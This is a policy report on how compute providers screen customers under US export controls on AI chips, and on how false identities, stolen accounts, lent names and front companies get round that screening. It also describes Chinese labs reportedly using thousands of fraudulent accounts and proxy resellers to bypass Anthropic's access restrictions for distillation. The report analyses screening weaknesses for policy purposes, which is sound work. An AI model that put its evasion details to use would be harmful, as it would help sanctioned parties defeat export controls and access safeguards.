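# Evasion of customer screening by compute providers, and how well the screening is likely to work

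## How customer screening by compute providers works and what the law now requires

Compute providers are companies that rent out computing power over a network. They range from the largest clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, to small firms with a few racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Customer screening means finding out, before and during a rental, who a customer is, who owns it and, sometimes, what it will do with the service. The usual name for this screening, a know-your-customer (KYC) check, comes from banking, where many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions.

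Governments care about customer screening partly because hackers stage attacks from rented servers, but the larger reason today is export control. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and buyers there could get the same computing power by renting the chips instead.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A compute provider keeps servers in a data center and rents them to customers, who control them over the internet. A customer opens an account, pays by card or signs a contract, and receives login details. Small customers pay by the hour. A company that wants to train a large model reserves hundreds or thousands of GPUs for months or years, usually at one site with fast cabling between them. It uploads its code and data, runs the job, and downloads the model's weights, a file of numbers that it keeps after the rental ends.

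Renting is an obvious substitute for someone barred from buying the chips. US export controls of October 2022, widened in October 2023, stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its most advanced products to Chinese companies. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) points out that the controls did not address renting. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Chinese AI firms were still legally renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not buy.

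Renting also spares the customer from having to smuggle hardware and build somewhere to put it. The drawback for a customer with something to hide is that the provider sees the account, the payments and the load on its machines, and can cut off access. A company that runs smuggled chips in its own building ordinarily has no provider that can cut it off.

### What a KYC check consists of

The provider first tries to confirm that the customer is a real person or company. It collects a name, an address, a telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses the customer connects from. It normally asks business customers for registration papers too.

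The next step, checking who owns the customer, is harder. A company registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company elsewhere, which may itself belong to a third company. A thorough provider follows this chain upwards to identify the beneficial owner and the ultimate parent, which are easily confused. The beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer, whatever name is on the contract. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain, and the location of its headquarters determines whether US chip rules apply. The two are often the same, but if a private individual owns the Singapore company outright, that individual is its beneficial owner and it has no parent company.

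Once the provider has the names, it compares them with government lists. US sanctions lists cover people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, and the Commerce Department's Entity List covers foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Software does this comparison in moments, but it misses newly founded companies because they are not on any list.

The provider may also ask what the customer intends to do, but it mostly has to trust an answer such as "We are training a translation model." Allison and Triolo note that cloud companies can see when a customer uses a great deal of capacity, but would probably have to rely on the customer for sensitive details such as how it tests its models and whether hackers have breached its systems.

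The last element is continued monitoring, because a company may change owners after the sign-up check, or someone else may get the account password. A careful provider watches for logins from unexpected countries, changes in who pays the bill, and jumps in use that do not fit the customer's stated business.

### Two measures of size

Rules on computing power usually apply only above a certain size, to avoid investigating every student who rents one GPU for an afternoon. US rules and proposals have measured size in two ways, which have different effects.

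Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's power used in US export controls. It is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. If it runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is the same at either bit length. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which is also about 15,800 each. Controls on single chips begin well below that level. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives the main cut-off as a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high enough performance per unit of area.

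A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number used in training measures the size of a training run. If the same chip ran at full speed for a day, or 86,400 seconds, it would perform 990 trillion × 86,400 operations, about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. (Real jobs get well under full speed.)

TPP thus measures how fast a set of machines can compute, and FLOP measures how much computation they have done. A small cluster will pass any limit in FLOP if it runs for long enough, but running longer will never take it past a limit in TPP.

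### US law before November 2026

The United States first tried to impose a general KYC duty on cloud providers in response to hacking. In 2020 investigators uncovered the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia got into US government networks, in part by hijacking Microsoft's managed cloud services. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules that would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Industry objected and the effort stalled. When the department formally proposed rules in January 2024, it also wanted to find out which foreigners were training large AI models on American servers.

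Under the proposal, as Allison and Triolo describe it, providers would have to run customer identification programs, collect the identity data listed above and take steps to identify beneficial owners as well as account holders. The rules would also apply to resellers, which buy computing power from a provider and sell it under their own contracts. When a provider or one of its resellers learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large model, the provider would have to report the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, information about the model and the customer's security practices. The government could then use "special measures" to make the provider close an account or refuse to open one.

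The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the department planned to issue a final rule by the end of that year, but the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing one. The proposal's status since then is unclear. It is safest to assume that it has no legal force and to read it as evidence of what officials thought a good check would include.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces export law's old position on cloud computing to a January 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. An export meant sending hardware, software or technology abroad, and letting a foreigner use a machine remotely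 did not involve sending any of these.

The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would expand the bureau's authority to cover foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. The Senate had not yet acted when the House voted. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

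Meanwhile the bureau had begun to introduce customer checks by other means. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register made KYC procedures a condition of licences for certain chip exports to China, requiring the company receiving the chips to screen out unauthorized remote users. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated that chips for any company headquartered in the restricted countries, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, needed a licence wherever the chips were going. Holland & Knight (2026) concluded from this that exporters and resellers should thoroughly investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users.

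### The remote access rule

On 16 November 2026 the bureau filed an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect at once and that the agency may revise after public comment. It came into force on 19 November. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

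The central provision is set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A party needs a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that is headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is. The restricted countries are Macau and those in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. D:5 includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

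The licence requirement applies to the chip, not the rental. This let the bureau act without the powers in the House bill, and it is why Wiley describes the rule as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, the old position on cloud services. Chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside the provision, because nobody exports them. The text includes the words "wherever located", but it introduces the rule as one about foreign data centers. The 2024 proposal would have covered customers such as a Chinese company renting from a data center in Virginia.

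Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and the government may infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking, but it is in a much better legal position if it checked properly and was deceived by a good forgery.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that, under the rule's operative section, knowledge at the time of the transaction determines whether the original sale needs a licence. The control also applies after the sale. If a data center that served only permitted customers later begins to supply restricted-country customers above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence too, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original purchase.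 Chips built into a foreign-made server are still subject to the rule.

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. That is about 760 high-end GPUs at 15,800 TPP each, or 2,500 chips that just meet the 4,800 TPP cut-off. As both law firms describe it, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A customer with 700 high-end GPUs, or about 11 million TPP, is therefore below the threshold whether it keeps them for a week or for two years.

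The count covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. A provider therefore cannot split a cluster between two linked buildings and count each half separately. Sites that are not linked in this way appear to count separately.

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each restricted-country customer or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and to volumes supplied to "companies" in another. Wiley's summary uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 high-end GPUs in the same data center, each has about 4.7 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they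 have about 14.2 million, which is above it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, which fits the combined count somewhat better. The word "aggregate" doesn't resolve the question, since it may only mean adding up chips. Morrison Foerster lists how aggregation works among the issues industry should consider commenting on. The bureau has also published answers to frequently asked questions about the rule, where a clarification would naturally appear. Until the point is settled, a cautious operator will add up the computing power of all its restricted-country customers.

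The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries, whereas the licence test is based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore start-up with a Chinese minority shareholder might well need no licence, but its provider is still supposed to know about the shareholder.

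The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products a shop displays or which videos a social network plays next, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which is what a provider is least able to verify, and GPUs that rank videos can also train language models.

Data centers that already served restricted-country customers above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". In early December 2026, some large rentals to Chinese companies are continuing under this grace period, so their existence is not by itself evidence of a violation.

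The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the US government never enforced.

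### Evasion, avoidance and the absence of a rule

Not all Chinese use of American chips abroad is "evasion", though people often call it that. For example, a Chinese company might rent 2,000 high-end GPUs, about 32 million TPP, from a data center in Japan, which is not one of the five countries where new chips need a licence regardless of the customer.

Going by the opinions of 2009 and 2014, the rental itself was a service that no export rule covered in August 2026. But chips exported *for* a company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence, and it is debatable whether a provider that bought GPUs with one big Chinese tenant in mind was buying them for that tenant. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

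Now suppose the company wants to start the same rental in December 2026, and the data center has to buy the chips. Someone in the supply chain needs a licence. The company is evading the rule if it signs through a Singapore firm that conceals its parent, or if it describes a training cluster as a recommender system. It is avoiding the rule lawfully if it rents 700 GPUs instead of 2,000, the data center bought those chips for its customers in general, and no other restricted-country customer shares the site. Staying small would not be enough in Malaysia, because new chips for a data center there need a licence at any size unless the company receiving them is American or has an American parent. The company could also apply for a licence.

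Cases from before 19 November 2026 in which a Chinese company rented abroad under its own name show how much demand there was and how large the gap was. They are almost no evidence of whether screening works, because no provider was obliged to turn the customer away. Cases in which somebody forged a document or hid an owner from a provider that was checking are rarer but much more informative.

The new rule also does not stop criminal groups in unrestricted countries from renting compute. Its tests concern where companies have their headquarters, so these groups can pass them without lying. Because the 2024 proposal is not in force, the only remaining barriers are the sanctions lists and any checks the provider chooses to make.

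### Where a check can fail

A KYC check is a series of inferences from what a customer shows to who will use the chips and for what, and it can go wrong at several points. The customer may give a false name or use an account stolen from a real person. The name may be genuine but the owner hidden, as when a front company signs the contract. If the provider sells through a reseller, it may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Someone can also split a large training run into pieces that each look too small to report or license. Finally, the chips may be in a country where the provider has little reason to examine its tenants closely and American officials cannot freely inspect the data center.

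## False identities and stolen accounts

A customer can pass as somebody else by inventing a person, stealing a real person's details, getting somebody to lend their name, or breaking into an honest customer's existing account, and each method leaves different traces.

### What a provider sees at sign-up

A provider usually sees the customer's name, postal address, payment details and network (IP) address, along with technical details of the device, such as the browser and operating system. Some providers also ask for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, often with a live picture of the customer's face for comparison.

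A payment card is stronger evidence of identity than it seems, because a bank has normally checked who holds it, and a provider that accepts the card is relying on that check. This is probably why DigitalOcean, a cloud company popular with small developers, refuses virtual and prepaid cards, although it accepts cryptocurrency from some customers. A network address is weaker evidence, because a customer can change it by using a relay in another country. Device details mainly help to link accounts. For example, forty accounts used from one laptop probably belong to one customer.

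| What the provider sees | Invented person | Real person lending a name | Account taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Stolen, or replaced by a payment method with no bank check behind it | Genuine | Genuine and already on file |
| Postal address | False or someone else's | Genuine | Genuine |
| Identity document | Forged or stolen | Genuine | The provider rarely asks again |
| Network address | No history to compare it with | Plausible if the traffic passes through the lender's home | Often differs from the customer's usual one |
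| Device | May match other false accounts | May match other borrowed accounts | Usually new to the account |

A document check is most useful against invented people and does almost nothing to stop someone who has taken over an existing account. After sign-up, the provider can also use the customer's behaviour as evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what providers already record for commercial reasons, including chip-hours, chip type, power draw and network use. A forged passport doesn't change these records, but they don't contain the user's real name.

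### Invented and stolen names

Perhaps the clearest case of someone renting computing power under someone else's identity involves cryptocurrency, not AI. In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained the personal data of Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024), Ho gained control of Merrill's online credit card accounts, set up an email address in Merrill's name and got Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google to supply $5.4 million worth of cloud computing. He used it to mine cryptocurrency between November 2017 and March 2018.

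Ho kept up the deception after signing up, and posed as Merrill at least 40 times. The US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* alleges that he talked providers into giving him more capacity and letting him pay later, and that he was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by volume of data use. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated emails to "Merrill" about payment failed. Ho later pleaded guilty in Singapore and received ten years in jail.

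Charles Parks of Nebraska did something similar in 2021, using various names and company affiliations. The US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* reports that he obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two well-known providers in about eight months. He falsely told one of them that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once. The providers raised his limits and, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), let him defer payment.

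Ho and Parks obtained special treatment as well as accounts, so their cases are better evidence of weak screening than a stolen card on a $50 account would be. But they were exposed in large part because they left bills unpaid. A customer backed by a government or a large company would pay on time, and we can't tell from either case how long a provider would take to notice a false customer who paid. Mining is also unusually easy to run on whatever machines a provider supplies, because each machine can work alone.

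False accounts can also be created in bulk. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The labs allegedly did this for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the labs used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced banned accounts with new ones.

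None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, since the labs are its competitors and it campaigns for export controls. But Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

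Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which may not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and request metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

These 24,000 accounts gave access to a chatbot rather than rented GPUs. Questions to a chatbot are independent of one another, so thousands of small accounts work about as well as one big one. A large training run normally needs closely connected chips, which thousands of accounts with one GPU each don't provide, though how far a customer can get by spreading one job over many accounts depends on the training method. However, a company that rents out bare machines would have less evidence for tracing false accounts to a lab, because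 it mostly sees how hard the machines are working, while Anthropic could examine the requests themselves.

Anthropic now asks some users to prove their identity, but it may still ban an account after its owner has passed the check. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists an unsupported location as one reason for such a ban.

### Names on loan

The best evidence on lent names comes from hiring. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies to earn money that sanctions otherwise deny it. The companies would not knowingly employ them, so the workers apply under other people's names.

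In March 2026 a US court sentenced three American men who had let overseas workers, probably North Koreans, use their names. The US Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes how the arrangement got through employers' vetting, which included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The employer sent a laptop to the American's home, and the worker operated it from overseas while appearing to be at that address. Nearly every signal in the table above was genuine, but the person using the laptop was not the person the employer thought it had hired.

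The three men received little for the use of their names. Their employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went overseas. One of the men, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, while the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. The court ordered those two to forfeit $681,926 and $409,876.

Other schemes used Americans' identities without their consent. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one that ran from about 2021 to October 2024, used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, and raised over $5 million for the North Korean government. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a man in Kyiv who sold stolen American identities to North Korean workers, who then got jobs at 40 companies.

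None of these people was renting GPUs, but most compute providers ask much less of a small customer than fingerprinting and a video interview. It therefore seems safe to infer that a lent name would get through an ordinary cloud sign-up with a document check. It is much less clear that a lent name would be enough for a large rental. Unlike a false worker, who receives money, a false customer has to pay, and a private individual who starts spending $500,000 a month on GPUs would look unusual even with a convincing passport. The larger North Korean scheme already relied on shell companies with their own bank accounts to make its workers look legitimate.

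People who lend their identities are also easier to find than invented people, because they have home addresses. In October 2024 investigators searched eight locations in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote access devices. In April 2026 the court sentenced two organisers to nine years and nearly eight years in prison. That may deter future lenders more than it deters the government that wants to use their identities.

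### Accounts taken over

A thief who takes over an existing account avoids the sign-up check, because the real customer has already passed it. Intruders often get into cloud systems this way. Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026) reports Google's finding that compromised identities played a part in 83% of intrusions into cloud and online software services in the second half of 2025. The figure is a share of intrusions, so it doesn't measure what fraction of customers lose their accounts.

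Thieves can start using a stolen account's machines within minutes. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders with valid customer credentials had cryptocurrency miners running within 10 minutes of gaining access. They did not need to exploit a flaw in AWS's own systems. They targeted machines with GPUs, among others, and tried to use up each victim's entire quota, the limit AWS sets on how much a customer can run. AWS's monitoring detected the stolen credentials because the intruders connected from an unusual network and location and issued commands unusual for the account.

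Others steal accounts to use AI models. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that this could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Sysdig, a security company, found that some thieves wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people whom AI services had banned or to organisations in sanctioned countries. These sales resemble what export officials worry about, although the buyers could use a finished model but did not control the chips. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group called Storm-2139 that entered customers' AI accounts with login details collected from public sources. Microsoft's court complaint named alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

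A stolen account is poorly suited to training a large model, because the victim's quota limits how many chips the thief can use and the victim gets the bill, which can reveal the theft. Cryptocurrency mining earns money from the first few minutes, so a miner loses little when the account closes, but a training run may need the same machines for weeks. The thief could look for a victim that already rents thousands of GPUs, but such a company would probably notice if those GPUs stopped doing its own work.

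Stricter KYC would do little to prevent the use of stolen accounts. Requiring a second proof of identity at each login and replacing permanent access keys with temporary ones would help more. AWS recommends both to its customers.

### What small GPU providers ask for

Smaller providers compete partly on how quickly a customer can get started, and their published requirements are light. Runpod, which rents GPUs by the second, lets people begin with $10. Under its payment rules, customers who pay in cryptocurrency must first complete any KYC check that applies, and business invoicing, which is for transactions above $5,000, goes through the sales team. Latitude.sh asks new customers for a card and then either a government-issued identity document or a $100 purchase of credit. Spheron requires a verified email address and sets a maximum deposit of $5,000. One marketplace's *FAQ* describes an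 account that needs only a verified email address and a password, with payment in cryptocurrency.

Providers may run checks beyond these stated rules without disclosing them, such as comparing names against sanctions lists or blocking suspicious connections. No researchers appear to have published a test in which they tried to rent GPUs with weak or false identification. The closest study is *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a hands-on review of "neoclouds", the newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. It tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and found serious failures to keep customers' data separate. But it assessed security and performance, and the providers knew who was borrowing the clusters. So there is no measured failure rate for identity checks at compute providers.

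### How far a false person can get

Long before a customer reaches thousands of chips, it runs into limits that providers set to avoid unpaid bills and to stop one customer from taking capacity that others need. These limits have little to do with KYC.

Large clouds often start new accounts with a GPU limit of zero. Google Cloud gives new accounts a global GPU quota and makes customers request increases for each chip model in each region. One paying customer posted Google's reply in the forum thread *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*. Google told him that his current quota was 0, that the most he could request was 0, and that his usage history did not qualify him for more. The T4 is an old and fairly weak chip. Another user, miend, reported in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0* that the sales team turned him down despite his long billing history, because his project was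 personal and did not belong to an organisation.

AWS reviews every request to raise a quota for its rented machines. According to an answer in its user forum, *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*, small increases are approved automatically, but AWS may ask about the intended use for large ones. A guide from TU Delft ICT Innovation shows a quota of zero for one family of GPU machines, and AWS Fundamentals lists zero as the default for reserved blocks of a much more powerful family.

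Smaller companies make it easier to sign up, but they still impose some limits. Latitude.sh gives new accounts on hourly plans a $100 spending limit and raises it to $500 for customers who pay consistently. Customers who want to spend more must talk to sales. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reviewed a marketplace where anyone could pay for GPUs by card or cryptocurrency but had to request a cluster. Some providers require prepayment. *Hydra Host*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes one marketplace that made users pay for a week in advance.

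These limits allow a rough estimate of how much compute someone could rent with a false personal identity. Runpod's default spending limit is $80 an hour. If an H100, the Nvidia GPU with a TPP of about 15,800, rents for $2 to $4 an hour, that limit covers 20 to 40 of them. Forty H100s running for a month at 40% of full speed would perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is useful for adapting or running an existing model. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 years.

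Ho and Parks each used a false identity to persuade someone to lift the limits. Ho obtained $5.4 million of computing over five months, an average of about $1,500 an hour, and Parks obtained $3.5 million over eight months, about $600 an hour. At the same assumed prices, Ho could have rented 375 to 750 H100s and Parks 150 to 300. Ho's total is probably near the top of what is possible, because he was impersonating a wealthy executive whose staff paid some of the invoices. Both frauds also happened before the present competition for AI chips, when providers had less reason to ration them.

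A false personal identity is probably enough to rent high-end GPUs only up to the low hundreds. This estimate rests on an assumed price and two old cases, and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. It also applies only to a single account. Twenty accounts at Runpod's default limit would add up to 400 to 800 H100s, though these would not be connected as GPUs in a single cluster are.

The remote access rule's threshold, about 760 such GPUs, is above that range, so a Chinese company that wants 40 GPUs in Japan usually won't need to lie about itself to avoid the rule. The people who need a false name to get 40 GPUs are mostly those on sanctions lists, those a provider has banned, and criminals who don't want to be traced.

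Renting 760 GPUs costs $1.1 million to $2.2 million a month, so a provider that wants a week's payment in advance will ask for roughly $250,000 to $500,000. A customer of that size negotiates a contract with a sales team, which will expect the customer to be a company.

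## Front companies and hidden ownership

Most of the limits that stop someone using a false identity from renting more than a few hundred GPUs don't apply to companies, and in many countries an agent will register a company within days for a few hundred dollars. The company can then open a bank account, sign a contract for GPUs and pay its bills on time. A company that does this for an owner or user who wants to stay hidden is a front company. A provider that checks only the company's own name will find nothing wrong, because the company really exists.

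### How a provider traces an owner

The provider usually starts with a registry extract, an official record of a company's name, address, registration date and directors. Whether the extract also names the shareholders depends on where the company is registered. In Singapore it normally does, but Delaware, where many American companies register, doesn't collect owners' names.

The provider then asks the customer for an ownership chart, a diagram of the company's shareholders, their shareholders, and so on up to living people or a company listed on a stock exchange. Because the customer draws the chart, a careful provider also asks for a registry extract or a certified list of shareholders for every company in it.

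An ownership chart can be false, for example when it lists a nominee, a person who holds shares on paper for somebody else. The register extract will show the nominee's name and look genuine. Even an accurate chart can mislead, because people can control a company without owning its shares. The provider should also ask who appoints the directors, who can veto the budget, who lent the company its money and who holds the administrator passwords for the rented machines. The answers are mostly in private contracts, which public registers don't contain.

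The provider needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, because the licence test in the remote access rule depends on it, as Morrison Foerster explains. The parent may be registered somewhere else. Alibaba's listed parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

### One chain and three tests

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. Marlin, a Singapore company, wants to rent 2,000 GPUs. Jade, an offshore holding company, owns 45% of Marlin. Ms Tan, the Singaporean founder, owns 40%, and employees own the other 15%. Northgate, a Shenzhen manufacturer on the US Entity List, owns 60% of Jade, and unconnected investors own the rest. A shareholder agreement lets Jade appoint three of Marlin's five directors.

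Under a 25% ownership test, the usual method is to multiply the stakes along the chain. Northgate's stake in Marlin is 60% of 45%, or 27%, so it counts as an owner. US banks also use a 25% test, but they apply it to individuals. If a Mr Wu owns half of Northgate, his share of Marlin is 13.5%, so the bank's form will list Ms Tan as the only owner. The bank must also record one person who manages the company, but Marlin can name its chief executive. A provider that copied the bank's form might find no link between Marlin and China.

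The 50% test in US export law, which is currently suspended, instead applies to one ownership link at a time (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, 2025). If a listed company owns at least half of a second company, the second company is restricted too, and its whole stake in a third company then counts toward the 50% test. Jade is restricted because Northgate owns 60% of it, but Marlin is not restricted because Jade owns only 45% of it. If Jade bought another 5% of Marlin from the employees, Marlin would become restricted, even though Northgate's multiplied share would be only 30%.

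A test of control does not depend on these percentages. Northgate controls Jade, and Jade picks most of Marlin's board, so Northgate controls Marlin. The table shows what happens if Jade trades a few shares with the employees but the agreement about directors stays the same.

| Jade's stake in Marlin | Northgate's multiplied share | Does Northgate pass 25%? | Is Marlin restricted under the 50% test? | Does Northgate control Marlin? |
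|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | No | No | Yes |
| 45% | 27% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 50% | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Moving a tenth of the shares reverses the result of both percentage tests without changing who runs the company. The control test is much harder to escape on paper, but the provider can apply it only if it learns about the shareholders' agreement, which Marlin has every reason not to mention.

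It is also debatable whether Marlin has an ultimate parent in China, because no company owns a majority of it. If a parent must hold a majority, Marlin is a Singapore company. If control is enough, its ultimate parent is Northgate, and buying chips for a rental of this size requires a licence. A provider would be unwise to assume that a parent must hold a majority, because the due diligence that the remote access rule requires covers control as well as ownership.

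Companies that write their own policies also have to choose an ownership threshold. In 2025 Anthropic decided to cut ties with companies more than 50% owned by a parent in China, according to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*. As Axios describes it, that policy would not cover a joint venture in which a Chinese company owns exactly half, but the US government's test would if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List, because that test starts at 50%.

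### How easily someone can buy an anonymous company

All of these tests assume that someone has recorded the real owner. International standards require the firms that set up and sell companies to identify their customers. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do by sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace back to the buyer.

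*Global Shell Games* (2014), Sharman's guest post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, describes emails sent to sellers of shell companies from 21 invented identities. Some identities looked harmless, while others fitted the profile of a money launderer, a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Even obvious signs of crime often made little difference to how sellers responded.

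The researchers also varied the wording of their emails to see what would make firms more careful. In one part of the project, they posed as consultants and approached 1,264 firms (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2013, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*). *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues 2017) describes emails that mentioned international law, the threat of penalties or norms of proper behaviour, and a neutral version for comparison. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so differences in the replies should reflect the wording rather than the kind of firm.

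Firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. The tax-haven firms also responded to the mention of international law. This is evidence against treating a Cayman company as suspicious and an American one as safe, as a compute provider might.

A buyer needs only one careless seller. If 22% of replies include no request for documents and the replies are independent, a buyer who receives ten has about a 92% chance of getting at least one such reply (1 − 0.78^10). Choosing sellers by reputation would presumably raise that chance.

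These figures are for offers made by email, not registered companies, and some of the firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) also note in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the emails date from 2011 and 2012. Many countries have tightened their rules since then.

A front company also needs a way to pay, so it matters whether banks are stricter. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe a later worldwide experiment in which they asked banks and intermediary firms for anonymous access to the financial system. They wanted to test whether risk-based screening rules keep out criminal money. That version is a conference draft marked as not for further circulation, so it is safer not to rely on its figures here.

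The shell-company experiment measured how easily someone can obtain a front company. Nobody seems to have measured how often compute providers accept one as a customer, so it is unclear how far the results apply to compute. A provider negotiating a rental worth $1 million a month has much more at stake than a firm that sells companies, which may earn a small fee and never hear from the buyer again. The provider also has more time to notice that the customer has no staff, website or history. But its main worry is usually whether the customer will pay, and a front company with a rich hidden owner can pass a credit check more easily than an honest start-up.

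If the firm that sold a front company never recorded the buyer's identity, neither a compute provider nor an investigator with a court order can later find the name in that firm's files.

### The records behind the check

American providers have no public list of beneficial owners to consult. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to make most small companies report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there still had to report.

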